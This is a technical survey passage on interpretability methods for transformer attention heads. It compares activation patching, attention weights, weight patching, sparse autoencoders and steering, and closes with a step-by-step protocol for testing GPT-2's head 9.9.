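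In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights separately from the parameters that compute them. A researcher who sets the weights by hand for one review may choose values that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they partly accepted the correlation test and mainly disputed how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights.

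### An important input with almost no attention

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found a clear mismatch between attention and patching in a small transformer trained to predict whether an elliptic curve, which is defined by a type of cubic equation, has rank 0 or 1. The rank is 0 if the equation has finitely many rational solutions, and higher if it has infinitely many. The model's input is 128 numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{128}$, which come from counting the equation's solutions modulo primes. Its predictions are right about 99% of the time.

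Konda patched the residual stream at one input position at a time, using pairs of curves with different ranks. The table shows four of the inputs:

| Input | Patching effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | 0.034 | Below 0.01 |
| $a_{13}$ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| $a_{19}$ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| $a_{11}$ | Below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The input with the largest effect, $a_{31}$, receives almost no attention from this head, while $a_{11}$ receives the most attention of the four but isn't among the ten most important inputs. This comparison is limited because the attention weights come from only one of the four heads in the first layer, and another head may attend more to $a_{31}$. Even the largest effect is also only 3.4% of the difference between the two runs.

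A mismatch like this can also occur within a single head. If the attention weights stay the same, patching position $j$ changes the head's mixed values by $a_{ij}\,\Delta v_j$, the attention weight times the change in the value. An attention plot shows only the weight. A position with a weight of 0.01 and a value change of 4 contributes 0.04, more than the 0.03 from a position with a weight of 0.10 and a value change of 0.3.

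Attention was a better guide to the general pattern. Konda trained 50 copies of the model, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to inputs at prime positions than to those at other positions. This fits the mathematics, since the values at prime positions determine the rest.

### Attention patterns and the effect of removing heads

Where a head attends isn't enough to predict whether the model needs it. Pinier and colleagues found many *novelty heads*, which attend to a symbol that occurs only once in a pattern, such as the B in AAABAAA. People tend to look at that symbol too. But when they removed 800 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5%, compared with less than 50% after removing 800 random heads. Across all 17 models, removing novelty heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points more than removing random heads did. Function-vector heads, which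 the models did need, attended to the same symbol in patterns where it was also the answer.

In other cases, attention patterns and interventions pick out the same heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues found that the most important heads in a translation model often had recognisable linguistic roles. When they trained the model to switch off as many heads as possible, it switched off these specialised heads last. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the part that processes the source sentence lowered the translation score by only 0.15 BLEU points. By contrast, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) finds that removing most heads across the whole network severely damages performance, although many individual layers can work with a single head.

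Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that intervening on heads gives stronger evidence than plotting their attention or measuring correlations. This is right when the question is whether an answer depends on a head. But intervening on a single head can still miss its importance if another head can take over its role.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) may contain an example. It ranks heads by their contributions to the logits and compares the top ten with those found by patching. In Gemma-3-12B, several first-layer heads rank highly for their contributions but not for their individual patching effects. One explanation in the paper is that other components compensate when one of these heads is patched alone. Removing the top-ranked heads together caused serious damage, but a group test can't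 show that every head in the group matters, and the paper acknowledges that some of these heads may be artefacts of the scoring method. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, a score based on where heads attend predicted their causal effects better than any of the scores based on what they write.

### Where a capability is stored

Activation patching also doesn't show whether a head produces a signal or passes on one that an earlier component wrote. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for distinguishing the two. It requires two versions of a model with the same architecture, such as a base model and one trained further to follow instructions. The researcher copies one component's weights from the instruction-trained version into the base model, runs the base model on an ordinary prompt and measures how much of the instruction-trained version's behaviour appears.

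To score this, Sun and colleagues first compared the trained model's residual stream with and without an instruction, which gave them a direction that represents following it. Let $F$ be how closely a model's residual stream matches this direction at a chosen layer. The effect of component $c$ is

$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base model with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{trained model}) - F(\text{base model})}$$

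averaged over prompts. If $F$ is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained model and 0.3 after the patch, the effect is 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also patched activations from the trained model into the base model on the same prompt and scored them in the same way.

Comparing activation patching with weight patching distinguishes components that store a learned ability from those that pass signals along. Suppose an early neuron has learned to detect the instruction "answer in capital letters", and a later head copies the neuron's signal to where the model uses it. Patching the head's activation into the base model inserts the signal itself, so the head gets a high score. Patching the head's weights improves only its ability to copy, so the head may get a low score because the base model may have no signal for it to copy.

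Sun and colleagues found roughly this pattern on the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B. Activation patching mainly picked out heads and neurons in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out more neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads identified by activation patching reduced performance sharply, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons identified by weight patching recovered much more.

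The researchers also traced the top 20 heads found by activation patching back to the neurons that supplied them. Across six instruction-following tasks, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight patching averaged about 35%, or 49% for the five heads with the greatest overlap. Random sets of neurons would overlap far less. The test is not fully independent, though, because both methods use the same differences between the two models' weights.

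Weight patching finds only what further training changed. A component that already had the necessary weights in the base model scores 0, even if the capability depends on it. Because several heads can share keys and values, Sun and colleagues replaced only the weights for a head's queries and output. A head that had learned to extract new information through its values could also get a low score that understates its role.

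### Methods and the questions they answer

Two methods can rank heads differently without either being wrong, because a high score answers a different question in each case:

| Method | Question it answers | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising one head | Does restoring this head's output bring back the answer? | Whether other heads could also do so |
| Noising or ablating one head | Does the answer get worse without the head's usual output? | What the head computes |
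| Direct logit attribution | How much does the head itself add to the answer's logit? | Whether other components would make up for its loss |
| RSA | Are the head's outputs alike for prompts that share a concept? | Whether later layers use the concept |
| Probe | Can a classifier read a property from the head's output? | Whether later layers use the property |
| Brain similarity | Do the head's outputs differ between patterns in the way that brain activity does? | Whether the model needs the head for the task |
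| Attention weights | Which positions does the head read from? | How much the information there affects the answer |
| Induction score | Does the head attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token? | Whether the head matters for tasks other than repeating text |
| Weight patching | Do the component's newly trained weights bring the capability into the base model? | What the weights common to both models contribute |

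## How are patching and other methods combined, and does it help?

To call head 9.9 a Name Mover is to claim three things: the head attends to the right name, it copies that name, and the model's answer depends on this. An attention plot is evidence for the first claim, the head's weights for the second, and patching for the third. No single method provides evidence for all three, so researchers often apply several to the same heads.

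### The argument for combining

The argument has three premises:

1. Each method answers its own question and leaves others open.
2. Each method has its own errors. An attention plot can highlight a token that doesn't affect the answer, a probe can read information that the model never uses, and patching can miss a head that has a backup.
3. If two methods rarely make the same mistake, a false claim will rarely pass both tests.

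A claim that passes both tests has more support than either test could give it alone. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) blames the most overconfident recent claims in interpretability on researchers who used one technique without checking it against others.

The strength of the argument depends mainly on the third premise. If T means that the claim is true and F that it is false, the odds after two passed tests are

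$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{both})}{P(F \mid \text{both})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{pass}_1 \mid T)}{P(\text{pass}_1 \mid F)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{pass}_2 \mid T, \text{pass}_1)}{P(\text{pass}_2 \mid F, \text{pass}_1)}$$

Suppose that 20% of candidate claims are true, and that each test passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A claim that passes one test has a 53% chance of being true. If the tests err independently, passing both raises this to 84%. But if 80% of the false claims that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance rises only to 56%. The real rates are unknown, so researchers have to judge whether the methods are likely to produce the same errors, based on how they work.

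The two tests must also address the same claim. Patching and RSA address different claims, so their different rankings don't conflict.

### Readers and writers of a misleading cue

Language models often give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for this in multiple-choice tests. They used four kinds of cue. One suggested an answer, and another made it look as if the model had already given one. A third added a fact about one of the wrong options that had no bearing on the question, and the last was an example that answers the same question incorrectly.

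The researchers first used patching. They collected questions where the cue made the model switch from the right answer to the cued one, then replaced heads' outputs at the last token with those from the prompt without the cue. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching the top eight heads together reversed 69–92% of the switches, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In two of these models, the researchers also chose heads using only three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. Patching those heads reversed 60–98% of the switches.

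They then used attention patterns to sort the heads. *Readers* most often attend to the letter of the cued option. *Writers* reverse many switches when patched but mostly attend elsewhere. The labels suggest that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers. To test this in Gemma-2-2b, the researchers patched three early readers, first normally and then with the writers frozen at their outputs from the cued prompt:

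| Heads patched | Switches reversed (of 76) | Switches reversed with writers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Three early readers | 17 | 1 |
| Three random heads from the circuit's layers | 10 | 3 |

The readers' effects pass mostly through the writers (first row), but so do the random heads' effects, so the path isn't specific to readers. In the larger models, most readers had almost no effect when patched alone.

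The attention score is also ambiguous, because the cued letter appears in the list of options as well as in the cue. Even without the cue, the readers attended most to that letter on 22–47% of the questions where the model chose that option anyway, compared with 4% of those it got right, so their attention partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues treat the labels as descriptive. Attention patterns suggested a division of roles that patching scores alone would not have revealed, but the random-head control then weakened the evidence for it.

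A later experiment intervened directly on attention in two models. A final stage of reinforcement learning had made both models more responsive to cues. For each model, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers, just below the readers, between the versions from before and after that stage. This moved each version's response to suggested answers 61–73% of the way to the other's.

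In one model, the exchange failed a control that the researchers had set in advance, because some random sets of layers had effects just as large. Those sets included the layer with the main writer. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per model that avoided this layer, and every one moved the response by less than 30%. Adjusting only the readers' attention produced no such shift in one model and less than half of it in the other, so the readers explain at most part of the shift.

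### Patching, controls and function vectors

Wessel combined patching with function vectors to study how models complete ABA and ABB patterns. Earlier researchers had proposed three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, symbolic induction heads work out which variable comes next, and retrieval heads find the matching token. Wessel patched outputs from a prompt with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The results for ABA in Gemma 2-2B were as follows:

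| Prompt | Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | None | 99% |
| One example | None | 17% |
| One example | Patch retrieval heads | 67% |
| One example | Patch all three groups | 88% |
| No examples | None | 1% |
| No examples | Patch retrieval heads | 18% |
| No examples | Patch symbolic induction and retrieval heads | 56% |
| No examples | Add function vector | 86% |
| No examples | Add function vector, ablate symbolic induction heads | 65% |
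| No examples | Add function vector, ablate retrieval heads | 13% |

Patching random heads into the prompt without examples left accuracy below 1%, so the effect is specific to the circuit. Wessel's control with different tokens tests whether the patch carried the answer itself instead of the rule. On one-example prompts in Llama 3.1-8B, patching the symbolic induction heads gave 83% accuracy with both different and matching tokens. Patching with different tokens produced 69% of the original gain in Gemma and only 52% in Qwen 3-4B, so the heads in those models seem to carry some information about the particular tokens as well.

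The last three rows add evidence about the order of the stages. A function vector can partly replace the symbolic induction heads (on ABB, removing those heads made no difference), but it has little effect without the retrieval heads. Patching the groups separately would not have shown this.

The function vector isn't independent evidence about which heads belong to the circuit, because Wessel built it from heads found by the same patching analysis. Wessel also multiplied it by 25, making the signal much stronger than the heads normally produce. The patching analysis compares the two rules, so it can miss early heads that do the same work for both. Wessel considers this a likely reason why patching reached 88% rather than 99%.

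### Five stages on a familiar task

Munigety proposes a five-stage pipeline and runs it on IOI in GPT-2 small. The researcher states hypotheses in advance, extracts features, tests them by intervention, repeats the tests on altered prompts, and evaluates a practical use.

Patching at the final token gave head 9.9 a score of 1.02, which is full recovery. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 scored 0.32 and 0.11, and head 10.7 scored −0.54. (Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a Negative Name Mover.)

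To find out what information was present at this point, Munigety trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the residual stream at layer 9. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called *features*, from a long list it has learned. For each of 16 names, at least one feature responded strongly when the name was the right answer and weakly when it was the repeated name.

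Ablating 15 of those features together lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%, even though they look like the model's way of storing the answer. Among the ten features that Munigety examined more closely, the most selective ones tended to have the smallest effects (correlation −0.56). Ten is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to rank features by selectivity.

On prompts reworded to the form "it was John who handed a bottle to", head 9.9 still scored 0.96. The features also still responded, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Checking only whether the features responded would have made them look as robust as the head.

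### From patching to steering

Researchers often use probes to choose which heads to steer, but a probe can succeed on a head that the model doesn't use for the task. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* selects heads by patching instead. It studies whether three models that process images can tell left from right, above from below and in front from behind. Each prompt pair uses the same question with two images, and the objects swap places between the images.

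After ranking the heads by patching, the researchers ablated them in groups. Removing the top 1, 7 or 12 heads, depending on the model, typically eliminated at least 90% of the preference for the right answer. These heads make up at most 1% of those in the language part of each model. But keeping only the top-ranked heads and ablating the rest worked only when the researchers kept at least 71% of all heads. This second test ruled out a small circuit that does the task by itself, which patching and the first ablation test might have suggested.

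They then steered the necessary heads. Let $h$ be a head's output, $\mu$ its average and $v$ a direction of length 1 that separates opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". The steered output is

$$h + \alpha\,\big[(h - \mu)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

With the chosen strength of $\alpha = 2.75$, a head that leans 0.4 towards "left" ends up leaning 1.5. The method amplifies the direction in which a head already leans and can't supply information that the head lacks. Average accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma3, 6.5 in Ministral3 and 1.4 in InternVL3.5, which was already right 96.5% of the time. Steering random heads didn't reproduce these gains, which is evidence that the choice of heads matters. Showing that patching selects better targets than probing would require steering both sets of heads in the same way.

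### One head can have several functions

All these studies treat a head as a single unit. Kadem and Zheng point out that if a head has several functions, ablating it disrupts all of them. The result then shows that the head is important but not which function is responsible.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found three behaviours in one attention head of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had identified it as a head that helps the model track the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

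Even a correctly identified behaviour may have unexpected limits. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, but in tests that varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of the head's features had suggested this cutoff.

Another head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Most of what Luger and colleagues saw fitted the broader function of finding the content that the model is about to repeat. They think this head, by contrast, probably has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. A label based on a narrow task can therefore be too narrow or leave out unrelated functions.

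The opposite problem is that one function can be spread over many heads. In the spatial-relations study, patching single heads in the part of the model that processes the image had almost no effect, but patching that part's whole output recovered 98–100% of the answer. The information clearly passes through that part, but a researcher who patched only single heads could conclude that nothing there matters.

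### Splitting a head's output into features

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to separate functions within a head. Writing $o$ for an activation, the network computes

$$c = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,o + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes $\hat{o}$ close to $o$ while keeping most of the coefficients in $c$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction.

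*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine the ten features most closely linked to each attention head in GPT-2 small. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten were closely related. The paper concludes that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks, but notes that it may have missed some single-function heads because a pattern may be visible only at a certain level of abstraction.

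To check the result without the autoencoder, the researchers chose head 10.2 and built a dataset for each of two tasks that its features suggested. They then ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both datasets, which supports what the features suggested, but only for one of the heads counted in the 90%.

A researcher can also patch a single feature. If $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $c_f$ its coefficient, the patched output is

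$$o_{\text{destination}} + \big(c_f^{\text{source}} - c_f^{\text{destination}}\big)\,d_f$$

Patching only some of a head's autoencoder features leaves its other functions intact, but it combines part of one run with part of another, which is how the subspace illusion arises. The risk should be lower than with a trained direction, such as one found by DAS, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations rather than to produce a desired answer. Some risk remains, so the later layers still need checking.

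Predicting how one feature affects others is also difficult because many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features, for example the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that removing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74–89% of cases. *Attribution graphs*, which estimate the influence of each feature on others from gradients, usually keep the original selection. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, their median error was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Selecting the features again from the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121, but the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output changed on a test of subject–verb agreement.

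Candidate features can also reflect the wording of a prompt. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to spatial relations in three models that process images. When they replaced the spatial questions with neutral ones, only about 60% of the candidates still responded. Removing the strongest of these one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 10–15% on average in the three models and barely affected accuracy on general questions about images. These averages may overstate the features' overall importance, because the researchers tested each feature on examples chosen from those that activated it most. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists further problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when training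 starts from a different random seed.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Splitting the output doesn't explain what draws a head's attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention score instead. If the residual stream at positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum of features $f_m$ and $f_n$ with coefficients $c_m^i$ and $c_n^j$, the score before scaling is

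$$(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) = \sum_{m,n} c_m^i\, c_n^j\,(f_m W_Q)\cdot(f_n W_K) \;+\; \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one from the query and one from the key. To use invented numbers, suppose the query has an "about to answer a multiple-choice question" feature with a coefficient of 2, and one option has a "correct answer" feature with a coefficient of 3. If the dot product for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also measures how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another, which identifies the heads worth examining.

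In one example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

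The effect required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When the attention of the other heads was frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, so later heads had probably been compensating. Intervening on only one or two heads might have failed even though the explanation was right.

The decomposition explains a score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of every other position. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also label heads by their role in the prompt they are studying and don't expect the labels to cover everything the heads do.

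Luger and colleagues later used the same decomposition in a case where one method corrected another. One head in Haiku seemed to link places with people, but it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. They guessed that the head looks for items that don't belong together. They tested this on 185 sentences, each listing five cities described as being in a country, one of which was foreign. In 98% of cases, the foreign city received more attention from the country's name than any of the other four.

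In one remaining puzzling example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The decomposition showed that an earlier head had put a feature for Zambia at the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected from the explanation. The researchers still consider the explanation partial because many examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit it. All this evidence is about where the head attends, so a claim about the model's answers would require patching as well.

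### Making the model easier to analyse

Another approach is to change the model so that simple methods work better. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every attention connection a gate that is either open or closed. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates, while requiring the model to predict text about as well as before. Only 0.22% of connections stayed open in GPT-2, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B.

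One study used patching to rank the heads in original and sparse models, then counted how many heads each model had to keep to preserve 90% of its preference for the right answer. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine. Most of the nine have the attention pattern of induction heads, which makes the result easy to interpret. Across several tasks, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones.

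The comparison of 61 with nine comes from a single prompt. Draye and colleagues also ablated the remaining heads in two ways, with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. They did this for both the original and the sparse versions, so the rule doesn't obviously favour either, but the counts are lower than a fixed method would give. A more basic limitation is that the nine heads explain the retrained model. It predicts text almost as well as the original but may use different heads to do so, so explaining the original would still require patching its heads.

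### Testing the argument

Methods that use the same prompts can miss the same things. If a head does the same thing under both of Wessel's rules, neither the original patching analysis nor a function vector built from its results will reveal it. Adding a third method on the same prompt pairs wouldn't help. Researchers can instead change the prompts, as Gupta and colleagues did by leaving out one kind of cue, or include a method that doesn't use the prompts, such as McDougall and colleagues' analysis of head 10.7's weights.

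Using more methods also gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result. If five independent tests each pass a false claim 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes it is 23%, while the chance that all five do is about one in three million. Combining methods is therefore a safeguard only if researchers decide in advance which tests a claim has to pass, and then report any it fails. Gupta and colleagues reported their failures, and the failed control showed that the main writer's layer also mattered.

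A claim about a head's role can fail one test after passing several others. Quirke's clock-time head passed tests of necessity, decodability and repair, then failed the transfer test. The proposed path from readers to writers seemed to pass until the researchers patched random heads. Both failures came to light through an additional test, which supports combining methods, but the choice of tests matters more than their number. A control that would expose the most likely mistake is more useful than several methods that all assume the proposed role is correct.

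For some practical purposes, one method is enough. Munigety imagines a company that uses GPT-2's answers in customer service, where 2% of answers are wrong, each missed error costs \$50 and each false alarm costs \$0.42. A monitor based only on the autoencoder's features would reduce the cost per 1,000 queries from \$1,000 to \$8.96. Adding a hand-written rule didn't reduce it further, although it would with other error rates or costs. The features were useful here even though ablating them had little effect, because a monitor only has to detect errors.

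Changing a model's behaviour is more demanding. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to a suggested answer, which removed 75% of the cue-following that the suggestion caused. This also removed 76% of the benefit when the suggested answer was right. A test with correct cues revealed this loss, which further evidence about which heads attend to the cue would not have shown.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether combining methods leads to better predictions about new interventions. The closest evidence is mixed. Patching alone was enough to choose heads that also worked for an unseen kind of cue. Li's correction improved predictions about features but worsened predictions about the output. Features led Luger and colleagues to a successful prediction that attention patterns alone would not have suggested, but nobody compared the two systematically.

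A proper test of whether combining methods helps would give one group of researchers only patching results and another group a combination of methods, with the same total computation for each. Both groups would predict the effects of interventions they had not seen. The patching group should be allowed to use its extra runs for joint patching and new prompts, since these might be more useful than a second method.

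### A protocol for one head

The following steps test the claim that, on IOI prompts, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small attends from the final "to" to the right name and copies it, and that the model's answer depends on this:

1. Write down the claim, the metric and the results that would count against it. Set aside some names and sentence templates for the last step.
2. Prepare two kinds of prompt pair. Changing which name is repeated can reveal where the head attends, and replacing "Mary" with "Alice" can reveal what it copies.
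3. Patch the head in both directions and check the individual logits. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, corrupting head 9.9 had only about a ninth of the effect of restoring it. The model can therefore mostly manage without it, and the claim of dependence needs a qualification.
4. Remove the other two Name Movers and corrupt head 9.9 again. If these heads had been covering for it, its effect should grow.
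5. Patch only the head's query from a prompt where "Mary" is the repeated name. Its attention should move from "Mary" to "John", and its direct contribution should now favour "John". Patch the queries of random heads in nearby layers as a control.
6. Patch only the values that the head reads at "Mary", using a prompt with "Alice" in that place. The head's direct contribution should now favour "Alice". If it still favours "Mary", the head isn't copying what it attends to. Wang and colleagues' test of the head's weights provides a check that depends less on the prompts.
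7. Examine the head on ordinary text, including randomly chosen passages as well as those where it is most active. If it has other functions, limit the claim to IOI and try to separate them with features.
8. Predict the results of new interventions on the names and templates set aside at the start. Compare these predictions with a simpler one, such as that the head's effect will equal its earlier average. On Munigety's reworded sentences, the simpler prediction would have been 1.02 and the result was 0.96, so that test can hardly favour the more detailed account. Patching in the values for an unseen name is more informative, because the claim predicts which name will gain and an average effect doesn't.
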